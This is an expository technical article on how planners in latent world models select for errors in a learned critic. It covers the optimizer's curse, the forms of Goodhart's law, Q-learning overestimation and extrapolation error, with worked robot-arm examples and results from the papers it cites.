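# Planners that exploit the errors of a learned critic in latent world models

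## The world model, the critic and the planner

A planning agent predicts where different courses of action would lead and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. In many robots and game-playing programs, one neural network, the world model, predicts what happens next, and another, the critic, estimates how well things will go from there. A search procedure, the planner, looks for the sequence of actions with the highest score. Selecting for high scores tends to favor plans that score well only because a network is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

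The running example is a robot arm that has to pick up a cube and put it down at a goal position, seeing the scene only through a camera. The task comes from OGBench, a public collection of simulated control tasks. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) used it to compare several planners.

### States, rewards and values

The state s is the full situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the cube. The action a is a motor command for one time step. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r, a number that encodes the task. In the worked examples below, the reward is how many centimetres closer the cube got to its goal during the step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly with some randomness.

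The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions of value. The value V(s) is the return to expect from following a given policy from state s onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in s and following the policy after that. The two definitions lead to the Bellman equation,

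Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected Q(s′, a′)),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. A value always belongs to some policy, so it makes no sense to call a critic's estimate too high without naming the policy whose return it should match.

### The planning objective

Raw images are hard to predict, so an encoder turns each image into a latent state z, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and the world model predicts these vectors instead. Applying the model repeatedly to a sequence of actions gives a rollout, a chain of predicted latent states. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tests a system of the same name on 104 control tasks. The system, which never turns latent states back into images, has five learned parts: the encoder, the latent dynamics d(z, a) that predict the next latent state, a reward model R(z, a), a critic Q(z, a), and a policy prior p(z) that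 proposes actions.

To score a plan of H actions, the planner adds up the discounted predicted rewards along the rollout and then adds the critic's value for the last latent state. For H = 3 that is

score = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃).

In general, the rewards cover H steps and the critic's value is multiplied by γᴴ. That value estimates the rewards that come after the plan ends. In an invented example with γ = 0.9, one plan for the arm closes the gripper on the cube and begins to lift, while another shoves the cube along the table towards a spot where it will get stuck.

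| Plan | Predicted rewards | Critic's value at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 0.81 + 0.729 × 6 = 5.18 |
| Push | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.71 + 0.729 × 3 = 4.90 |

The push scores 2.71 on predicted rewards alone, and the other plan scores 0.81. Adding the critic's value estimate puts the other plan ahead, and that estimate makes up more than four fifths of its total score.

An experiment in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) shows how much a short plan depends on that last term. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead. The experimenters kept its latent dynamics, dropped its reward model and critic, and scored plans by the decoded distance to a goal state. On two balancing tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, plans of up to 10 steps then did about as well as random behaviour. The agent needed plans of 20 to 50 steps to swing the pole up. At those lengths,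 a model that received the true state as input reached a return of about 900, matching the full system. A model that worked from images stalled at about 550 and 400 as its prediction errors accumulated. Longer plans therefore depend less on the critic and more on the world model.

### How the critic learns

Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the critic's estimates towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Suppose the arm's records contain a step on which the cube moved 1 cm, and the critic's estimate is 4 for that state and action and 5 for the next state. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The estimate of 4 is 1.5 below the target, so an update with step size 0.1 raises it to 4.15. Since the critic is a network, the same update also shifts its estimates for other states. Using an estimate in the target is called bootstrapping. If the 5 was wrong, part of the error spreads to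 the estimate for the earlier state.

TD-MPC2 trains five critics and keeps a slow-moving copy of each. As a precaution, it computes training targets from the lower of two copies picked at random. According to *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), the baseline planner instead averages two randomly chosen critics from the current set. The planner therefore maximises a score that lacks the precaution used in training.

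The choice of training states matters a good deal for these networks. The earlier system TD-MPC (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022, *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*) stores its experience in a replay buffer and draws short recorded sequences from it. The encoder processes only the first observation of each sequence. The latent dynamics model then predicts the later latent states from the recorded actions, and training compares the predicted latent states, rewards and values with targets built from the recorded data. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) calls this the "MuZero-style" approach, after the game-playing program MuZero. Training on predicted states exposes the critic to the dynamics model's ordinary errors, but only along action sequences that the agent actually took. During planning, the critic has to rate the final states of hundreds of sequences that the agent has never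 executed.

### Ways of searching for a plan

The cross-entropy method (CEM) starts from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences. It draws a batch, rolls each sequence out in the world model, and keeps the few that score best, called the elites. It then resets the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites and draws again. The pseudo-code in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) returns the final mean as the plan. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) list the usual settings for DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder. To plan how to push a T-shaped block, it uses 300 sequences per iteration, 30 elites and 30 iterations, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per round of planning.

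Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) weights every sequence by its score, whereas CEM keeps only the top ones. A sequence with score S gets a weight proportional to e^(τS), so at τ = 1 the grasp above would weigh about 1.3 times as much as the push, and a larger τ would widen the gap. Many implementations combine the two methods. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes one that selects the top sequences and then weights only those, as TD-MPC also does. MPPI remains the common choice for planners with a learned critic, according to *DPMPC* (2026). TD-MPC adds candidates from its learned policy to the random ones and starts each search from the previous solution shifted by one step. Early in training, it also plans over a shorter horizon, because the errors of an untrained model would otherwise dominate the result.

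The world model and the critic are both differentiable, so a planner can also compute how the score changes with each action and adjust the whole plan to raise the score. Sommer and Schilling's method, RP1, trains a network to make these adjustments and needs 9 rollouts per decision.

Tree search suits games, where the agent chooses among a limited number of moves. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, builds a tree of imagined positions one move at a time, mostly extending branches that have looked good so far.

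The Dreamer systems move the optimisation into training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) describes how DreamerV2 trains a policy and a critic on imagined trajectories that begin at encoded states from recorded sequences. The trained policy then chooses actions without further optimisation. Errors in the critic can still do harm, because training pushes the policy towards imagined states with high estimated values.

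Most planners discard most of each plan. TD-MPC executes the first action, looks at the new observation and plans again, which is called model predictive control (MPC). DINO-WM executes its whole plan and may plan up to three times. Replanning can prevent many failures. Yin and colleagues tested DINO-WM and a successor, DDP-WM, on two navigation tasks and counted 179 failures in 600 episodes after the first round of planning and 33 after the third. On the block-pushing task, DDP-WM's failures fell only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. Replanning does not correct a critic that overrates the same kind of state every time, because a new image corrects only the state from which the next search starts.

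### Planners that use a distance

Some planners have no critic. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor on recordings without rewards. The user supplies a goal image, and CEM minimises the squared distance between the last imagined latent state and the encoded image. Planning towards goal images also works outside simulation. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%.

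A fixed distance can mislead too. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction does not determine which of two goals is nearer. Stretching the latent space along some direction, and adjusting the encoder and the dynamics to match, leaves the predictions exactly as good but may reverse the order of the two distances. In their two-room navigation task, a spot just behind the dividing wall looks close but takes a long detour to reach. For goals 100 steps away, CEM on LeWorldModel succeeded in 13% of episodes with the fixed distance and in 73% with a learned critic.

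The critic was not always the better scorer. These are their success rates on LeWorldModel, in per cent, for the cube task with goals 25 steps away and for Reacher, where a two-link arm must match a target pose to within 0.05 radians:

| Planner | Rollouts | Cube, distance | Cube, critic | Reacher, distance | Reacher, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 9,000 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 63.3 |
| MPPI | 9,000 | 56.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
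| Gradient (Adam) | 3,000 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 71.7 |

An arm that does nothing already "succeeds" in 56% of these cube episodes, so MPPI with the latent distance achieved almost nothing. On Reacher, using the critic lowered CEM's success rate by 17 points and slightly helped the other two planners. This could be because the search finds the critic's mistakes or because the latent distance happens to suit a two-link arm, and the success rates aren't enough to tell which.

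### Three errors in a plan's score

Suppose the arm carries out a three-step plan for real and then follows its policy prior. Write ẑ for the latent states that the model predicted, z for the encodings of the images that the camera delivered, V for the critic's value under the policy prior, and G₃ for the discounted return really obtained after the third step. The plan's score minus its real return is then exactly the sum of these terms, where Σ runs over the three steps:

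| Source of error | Contribution | In the cube task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicted states | Σ γʰ[R(ẑₕ, aₕ) − R(zₕ, aₕ)] + γ³[V(ẑ₃) − V(z₃)] | The gripper misses, and the model predicts a held cube |
| Wrong predicted rewards | Σ γʰ[R(zₕ, aₕ) − rₕ] | The cube has not moved, and the reward model predicts 1 cm of progress |
| Wrong values at correctly predicted states | γ³[V(z₃) − G₃] | The cube is stuck as predicted, and the critic overrates that position |

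The missed grasp is a real case that Sommer and Schilling found when they inspected failed episodes. Now suppose the critic makes the error instead, rating the end of the push at 4 when the true value is 3. The push then scores 5.63, more than the grasp, so the planner chooses it and the arm pushes the cube into a dead end. Better dynamics would not have helped, because the world model had predicted that outcome perfectly.

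Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, derive a worst-case bound on how far a planning agent falls short of the best possible return. It has separate terms for errors in the dynamics, in the critic and in the search itself, and none for the reward model. An error ε in the critic enters as

[2 / (1 − γᴴ)] × [γᴴ(1 + γ²) / (1 − γ)²] × ε.

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ε is about 3,260 for one-step plans and about 970 for three-step plans, so longer plans weaken the critic's influence. But the bound is useless for predicting real losses, because the whole return cannot exceed 10 if no reward exceeds 1.

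Poor search can also produce bad plans, so a failed episode doesn't prove that a network was wrong. Yin and colleagues reran three published world models with a modified CEM that holds one action for each step of the model, keeping the models, cost functions and number of rollouts the same. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without changing a network. This figure doesn't separate failures where the original search missed a good plan from those where it wrongly preferred a bad one.

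### Online and offline learning

An agent that learns online acts, records what happens, updates its networks and acts again. TD-MPC2 works this way, and its planner collects the data. If the critic overrates some position of the cube, the arm may move the cube there and receive little reward, and training on that result can correct the critic. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't correct errors this way, because it trains on a fixed dataset that some other policy collected and interacts with the environment only after training.

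The standard offline benchmark is D4RL, from Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*. It pairs recorded datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators for testing the result. The tasks include mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and three simple running robots. For the runners, the dataset names tell who produced the data: "random" for an untrained policy, "medium" for a partly trained one, "medium-replay" for everything recorded on the way to that level, and "medium-expert" for an equal mixture of medium and expert data. D4RL reports

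normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

If random actions earn 20 and the expert earns 3,220, a policy that earns 1,620 scores 50.

Lu and colleagues built V-D4RL on the same principles but replaced the joint readings with camera images. It covers a walker, a running cheetah and a humanoid, with five kinds of dataset, each containing 100,000 steps by default. Its scores are returns rescaled from 0–1,000 to 0–100, so a score of 50 means a return of 500, not the midpoint between random and expert performance.

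Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) write in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark, but that its datasets depend on software nobody maintains any more. They regenerated its navigation and manipulation tasks and separately released new locomotion data. The experts behind the new data get 1.34 times the return of D4RL's experts on the cheetah and 1.49 times on the walker, so a score of 100 on the new data means a better policy than a score of 100 in older papers. The original tasks may also have become too easy. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes them as saturated since 2024 and instead uses OGBench, the source of the cube task.

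## How search selects for the critic's mistakes

A critic can be right on average and still be wrong about the plan that the planner picks. Suppose its errors average to zero over all the plans for moving the cube. The planner executes only the plan with the highest score, and a plan is more likely to score highest if the critic overestimates it. On average, the chosen plans therefore return less than their scores.

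### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler described this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They assumed the estimates were unbiased, meaning that for any project named in advance, the expected estimate equals the true value. Even so, the recommended project is worth less than its estimate on average.

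Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average overestimate of the best-scored plan can't be negative, and is positive whenever errors sometimes change the choice. If A is the best-scored plan and B is the truly best plan, the overestimate of A is score(A) − value(A). B is worth at least as much as A, so this is at least score(A) − value(B). A scores at least as high as B, so that difference is at least score(B) − value(B). The errors don't affect which plan is truly best, so score(B) − value(B) averages to zero.

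In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, all options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation for 256 options gives 2.83. This overestimate grows slowly because extreme normal errors are rare.

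Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revises the figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options lie one standard deviation of the error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the average overestimate is still 0.21.

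Errors shared equally by all options do not change their ranking. A critic that rates every position of the cube 2 points too high ranks the plans exactly as a perfect critic would. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option tends to look better than it is, whereas if the errors are identical, the average overestimate is zero. Plans that end in similar latent states probably have similar errors too, so 256 near-copies of one plan give the planner far fewer than 256 independent chances to find an overestimate.

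### A worked example with 256 plans

Suppose the plans' true returns and the critic's errors are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each plan's score is the sum of its true return and the critic's error, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The highest of 256 standard normal draws is 2.83 on average, so the highest score is about 2.83 × 1.41 = 4.0. True return and error have the same spread, so on average half of any score is true return. The chosen plan therefore has a true return of about 2.0.

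The chosen plan's score is twice its true return, but the plan is still better than a random one, which is worth 0. A perfect critic would have found a plan worth 2.83. Searching 10,000 plans raises the best score to 5.4 and the true return to 2.7, a small gain for forty times the computation.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how values are distributed. Here that means halving every score. The halved scores are correct on average, but they rank the plans in the same order, so the robot would still choose the same plan.

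### When a few plans leave the training data

Now suppose 1% of the plans end in latent states that are off-distribution for the critic, meaning unlike its training states, perhaps with the cube wedged under the gripper. Each of these plans has a true return of −3, and the critic's error on them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The errors still average to zero for every kind of plan.

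A typical off-distribution plan scores −3, while the best ordinary plan in a batch of 256 scores about 4.0. The planner therefore picks an off-distribution plan only if the critic overestimates its return by at least 7. That is 1.4 standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds about 8% of the time. A batch contains 2.56 off-distribution plans on average, so about 0.21 of them beat the best ordinary plan. The chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−0.21), or 19%. The expected true return is then roughly 0.81 × 2.0 + 0.19 × (−3) = 1.05.

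This shortcut treats the score to beat as fixed. The exact answer for n plans is

∫ n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ [0.99 f(x) × x/2 − 0.01 g(x) × 3] dx,

where f and g are the probability densities of the scores of ordinary and off-distribution plans, and F(x) is the chance that a random plan of either kind scores below x. It gives these results:

| Plans | Best ordinary score | Off-distribution plans in the batch | Chance that each one beats it | Chance that one is chosen | Expected true return |
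|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 16% | 1.6% | 1.02 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 11% | 5% | 1.35 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.56 | 8% | 19% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 100 | 5% | 99% | −2.9 |

The return peaks at around 70 plans. Beyond about 900, the planner does worse than picking a plan at random. As the number of plans increases, the best ordinary plan scores higher, so each off-distribution plan is less likely to beat it, but the number of off-distribution plans grows much faster than that score.

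Testing the critic on random plans would hardly reveal the problem. Only 1% of those plans are off-distribution, so they raise the critic's root-mean-square error only from 1.00 to 1.11. But when the planner has 10,000 plans to choose from, 99% of the plans the robot executes are off-distribution.

Part of the loss comes from assuming that off-distribution plans are bad. If their true returns had the same distribution as those of other plans, the best-scored of 10,000 plans would be worth about 0.5. Search would then waste most of its effort on noise, but it wouldn't lead to disaster. How bad unfamiliar states are depends on the task. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) planned with reward models trained on preference labels and found that searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%. But search still helped when a simulated arm had to open a window, although most of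 the states the arm reached were outside the labelled data even without search.

A Bayesian correction would change the ranking in this example by setting the value of every off-distribution plan to −3, whatever its score, so the planner would never choose one. But the correction requires knowing which plans are off-distribution and how large the critic's errors on them are. Ben-Haim raises the same objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy in general, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

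Real planners such as CEM use the best plans from one round to draw the next, so their plans aren't independent. In CEM's first round, with 300 sequences and 30 elites, a plan needs a score of about 1.8 to become an elite. Around 17% of the off-distribution plans would reach that, which raises their share from 1% of the batch to 1.7% of the elites. A single outlier hardly moves the average of 30 elites, so CEM has some protection against isolated errors. It has less when the critic overrates a whole region, because each round can then move the next batch further into that region.

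### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four forms, two of which describe the examples above.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The optimizer's curse is an example. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), calls it the most benign of the four types and the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the measure is imperfect. The option with the highest measure is still the best one to choose.

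In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to states where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible reasons. The learned relationship may be too simple, fitting familiar states but failing elsewhere, or the world may work differently in the new region, as when an arm that has only handled cubes on a table pushes one over the edge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. In the example with 1% off-distribution plans, a designer who tested searches of 10 and 50 plans would have seen only improvement.

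Several papers have worked out when harder selection helps and when it hurts. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this equals m/2, as in the first example. The correlation between score and true value among the top options falls to zero, but the true value keeps rising, a result they call "benign".

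The proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. When that sum is negative, even normally distributed errors can do damage. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the critic mostly overrates bad plans. The factor is then −0.5/2 = −0.25, so selecting for higher scores lowers the true value from the start. Small, independent, normal errors only waste some of the search effort, but large errors that favour bad plans are dangerous even if no single error is extreme.

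Errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, are dangerous too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors coincide with low true values, so stronger selection drives the true value down to its minimum. The example with off-distribution plans did not need heavy tails in this strict sense, since its errors were all normal and it was enough that they varied most for the worst plans.

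Bakshi and Bose tried to distinguish extremal Goodhart from the optimizer's curse in a running planner by checking how the reward model rated the episodes that the robot actually executed. In a drawer-opening task, with a reward model trained on computer-generated labels, harder search raised this rating sharply while the true return fell. They read this as extremal Goodhart, where the planner finds states that the reward model overrates. In a plate-sliding task, the rating fell along with the true return. That fits the optimizer's curse, where plans look good when chosen but lose their advantage when the planner searches again from the next state. They offer both explanations as interpretations and have not proved either.

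### Gradient search and adversarial examples

A sampling planner finds overrated plans by chance, while a gradient planner moves towards them directly because it adjusts the whole plan to raise the score. The score is the true return plus an error, so a step can raise the score by increasing either. Near a good plan, the true return levels off, and further steps mostly increase the error.

People make adversarial examples for image classifiers in much the same way. They compute how each pixel affects the output and shift every pixel slightly toward a wrong answer, so that the small effects add up. Suppose the arm's plan has 50 steps with five motor commands each, or 250 numbers, and the critic's error changes by 0.02 per unit of each number, upwards for some and downwards for others. Shifting every number by 0.1 in a random direction changes the error by about 0.1 × 0.02 × √250 = 0.03, because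 most of the effects cancel. Shifting each one in the direction given by the gradient changes the error by 0.1 × 0.02 × 250 = 0.5, about 16 times as much. For a three-step plan with 15 numbers, following the gradient changes the error only about four times as much as random shifts do.

The planner exploits the critic's errors by following its ordinary objective, without an attacker. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "adversarial" for cases where a second agent with its own goals games the measure. The gradient also passes through the world model, so the planner can exploit errors in the predicted dynamics as well as errors in the critic.

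### The same maximum inside training

Up to this point the critic has stayed fixed while the planner searched. Many agents also maximise over the critic's estimates during training, and then the selected errors end up in the critic itself. Q-learning, the classic method, trains each estimate towards

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

As Levine and colleagues explain, this follows from the Bellman equation if the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training a policy network to choose actions with high Q-values has a similar effect.

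Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed what happens when a network's errors average to zero. Suppose that n actions have the same true value and that independent errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The highest estimate is then too high by

c = ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average, and the training target is too high by γc. Say that the arm has five possible actions in the next state, each truly worth 5, and that the errors lie between −1 and +1. The highest estimate averages 5.67. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target becomes 6.1 when it should be 5.5.

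Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to the values of earlier states. If every state has the same kind of errors, the overestimate b of a value settles where b = γ(b + c), with c the error from a single maximum. This gives b = γc/(1 − γ), which for the arm is 6.0, or nine times c. With γ = 0.99 it would be 66. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes the same process in current deep learning systems, where bootstrapping from imperfect estimates can cause overestimation that persists throughout training.

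Thrun and Schwartz show how overestimation can ruin a policy, although overestimation that is the same everywhere would leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The only reward in their setting is 1 for reaching a goal, so values should rise with each step towards it. When γ is large, neighbouring values differ very little, and a small overestimate can reverse their order. If overestimation is as large as possible at every step, they expect learning to fail once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). For five actions and ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.9375. In a separate calculation for paths of 60 steps, ε has to be below 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

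They tested this on a simulated robot that had to drive around an obstacle. Even with the function approximator that worked best, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one of the less successful networks, learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, even though no true value could exceed 1. They expect less trouble in board games, where only a few moves are good and the estimates for other moves rarely come close to theirs. Fine-grained motor control is closer to the worst case, because many slightly different movements are about equally good.

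Van Hasselt (2010) proposed the first fix in *Double Q-learning*. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. To update A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the next state and uses B's estimate of that action in the target. To update B, it swaps the roles. The chosen action may have had the highest estimate because A's error was positive, but B's error is independent of A's, so B's estimate of that action is right on average. The method can underestimate instead, because the target falls below the value of the best action if A sometimes picks an inferior one.

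Van Hasselt's demonstration uses roulette. A player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates with one common learning-rate schedule, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule lowered the estimates to about $9.60, and Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning did with either schedule. The errors here come from the random payouts, so the problem doesn't require a neural network.

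Double estimators help less at planning time. In the first worked example, a second critic with independent errors would rate the winning plan at about 2.0, its true value, but the planner would still have chosen that plan using the first critic's scores. Garrabrant notes that, in general, a second measure with independent errors gives an unbiased estimate of the value of whatever the first one selected. With 10,000 plans, some of them off-distribution, that estimate would be about −2.9, a clear reason not to execute the plan. The second estimate is unbiased only if the errors are independent. Bakshi and Bose found that reward models trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes. Two critics trained on the same recordings may likewise both overrate a wedged cube.

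## Critic values that training never corrects

So far we have treated the critic's errors as random draws. In a real critic, some of the largest errors occur at inputs where training has no data to correct the critic's value. The network still outputs a value for these inputs, and bootstrapping can spread the error to the estimates for ordinary states. This happens with actions missing from a dataset and with impossible states that a faulty world model predicts, but it can also happen when the world model is perfect.

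### Actions missing from the dataset

Suppose the recordings contain a step that brings the gripper to a point just above the cube, and the arm always closed the gripper next. The training target for that step includes the critic's value for the policy's next action. If the new policy swings the arm sideways instead, the target includes the value of an action that the recordings don't contain at that point, and the critic can only extrapolate from other actions.

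Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error. They studied it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network to choose actions with high critic values. One DDPG agent controlled the robot, and another learned only from the recordings. They used three datasets of a million steps each:

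- everything the first agent did during training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety
- the first agent's experience with less noise, while both agents trained on it at the same time
- the behaviour of a fully trained expert

The agent that only watched did much worse than the one in control every time. The second dataset gave the most surprising result, because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, and the only difference was that one of them had chosen the actions in it. The watching agent's values diverged, but the agent in control could try the actions it overrated, and its values stayed stable. With the expert's data, the watching agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that its critic overrated, and it failed to learn.

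Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for a critic that stores its values in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a different environment, one in which every action missing from the dataset ends the episode and gives its own initial value as the reward. If the recorded actions in some state are worth 5 and the table started at 8, a missing action stays at 8 forever, and every target computed from that state uses the 8. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar trouble on Atari games, where existing algorithms scored below the policy that had collected their data.

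### States that exist only in the model

A world model can predict the result of an action that nobody recorded, which seems to offer a way to train the critic on such actions. In Dyna (1990), an agent trains its critic on real steps and on extra steps that a learned model generates. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues pointed out in *Hallucinating Value* (2020) that such a model can also predict states that don't exist, such as a gripper halfway inside the cube, which they call hallucinated states. The agent can never visit these states, so their values depend only on how the critic was initialised and how it generalises.

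One example is BorderWorld, a grid with a goal in the middle and a wall around the edge. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Moving west lowers the x-coordinate by one almost everywhere, so a network trained on such moves is likely to predict that moving west into the wall puts the agent inside it. Suppose all values start at 1 and γ = 0.9. The target for walking into the wall is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, where the 1 is the initial value of the state inside the wall. The true value of a square 20 steps from the goal is only 0.9¹⁹ = 0.14, so the agent prefers to walk into the wall.

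Online learning corrects many overestimates, but it can't correct this one directly, because the agent never gets inside the wall to learn the value of a square there. The agent may eventually learn that the wall blocks its way, but that would correct the world model rather than the critic's estimate. Jafferjee and colleagues doubt that a model of a complex environment will ever be free of such errors.

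Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, tested the idea by reversing the direction of the updates. A forward model generates an imagined state that follows a real one, and training moves the real state's value towards the imagined state's value. A backward model generates a state that might have come before the real one, so training can move the imagined state's value towards the real state's value. In a 42-by-42 BorderWorld grid, they deliberately gave the model a flaw at the wall. The three variants that could update real states towards imagined ones soon stopped improving and had high values along the wall. The two variants that updated only towards real states collected far more reward.

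The evidence is less clear on standard tasks, where the model's flaws came from ordinary training. The same three variants did worse than model-free Q-learning on Catcher and Puddleworld, but two of them beat it on CartPole. On Puddleworld, one of the variants that avoid imagined targets did worse than Q-learning too. The best variant also passes reward information back over several steps at once, which may explain part of its success.

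Reward models have the same difficulty with impossible states. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) uses a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 for a hit in the centre of the target. The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. Some patches are too small to include the bullet under the target, so the model predicts misshapen explosions that never appear in the game. A reward function could assign any reward to such an image and still be perfectly accurate in the real game.

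Talvitie's planner had no critic and added up predicted rewards over 20 imagined steps. Planning failed with a hand-written reward function that recognised only proper explosions. Talvitie then trained both the world model and the reward model on states from the world model's own rollouts, and the planner did about as well as it did with a perfect model.

A bound explains why this can work. Let sₜ be the real state and zₜ the imagined one after the same actions. If the environment is deterministic and the actions don't depend on the state, the average error in the value of a T-step rollout is at most

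Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × (expected |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|),

where Σ runs from t = 1 to T, R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one. The bound has no separate term for errors in the imagined states. A plan's score can be right even if every imagined state is wrong, provided that the reward model gives each one the reward of the real state in its place.

### A rollout that ends at an untrained state

Hallucinated states come from errors in the world model, but *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that can occur even when the model is perfect. Prediction errors grow with every imagined step, so most offline methods train the critic on short rollouts. Each rollout starts at a recorded state and follows the current policy for k steps, typically one to five. A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in k steps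 from a recorded state, but no policy can reach it in fewer. When transitions are random, the definition also covers states that can occur before the last step but are very unlikely to.

Suppose the recordings show the cube at positions from 0 to 10 cm along a line, the goal is at 5 cm, and the arm can move the cube by at most 1 cm per step. With k = 3, a rollout that starts at 10 cm and pushes outwards provides three training steps:

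| Imagined step | Reward | Estimate that training updates | Estimate in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 11 cm | −1 | Pushing outwards at 10 cm | Value at 11 cm |
| 11 → 12 cm | −1 | Pushing outwards at 11 cm | Value at 12 cm |
| 12 → 13 cm | −1 | Pushing outwards at 12 cm | Value at 13 cm |

The last target uses the critic's value at 13 cm. No rollout takes a step from 13 cm, so training never updates that value. A state at the end of one rollout can still have its value updated if other rollouts step from it. For example, a rollout from 8 to 11 cm also ends at an imagined state, but other rollouts continue past 11 cm and update its value.

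From 13 cm, the best policy returns the cube to the goal in 8 steps, which is worth 5.7 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the critic estimates 15.7, an error of 10. Through the targets, this error adds 9 to the estimate at 12 cm, 8.1 at 11 cm, and 7.3 at 10 cm. Sims and colleagues show that, in general, an error of ε at the final state contributes γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t.
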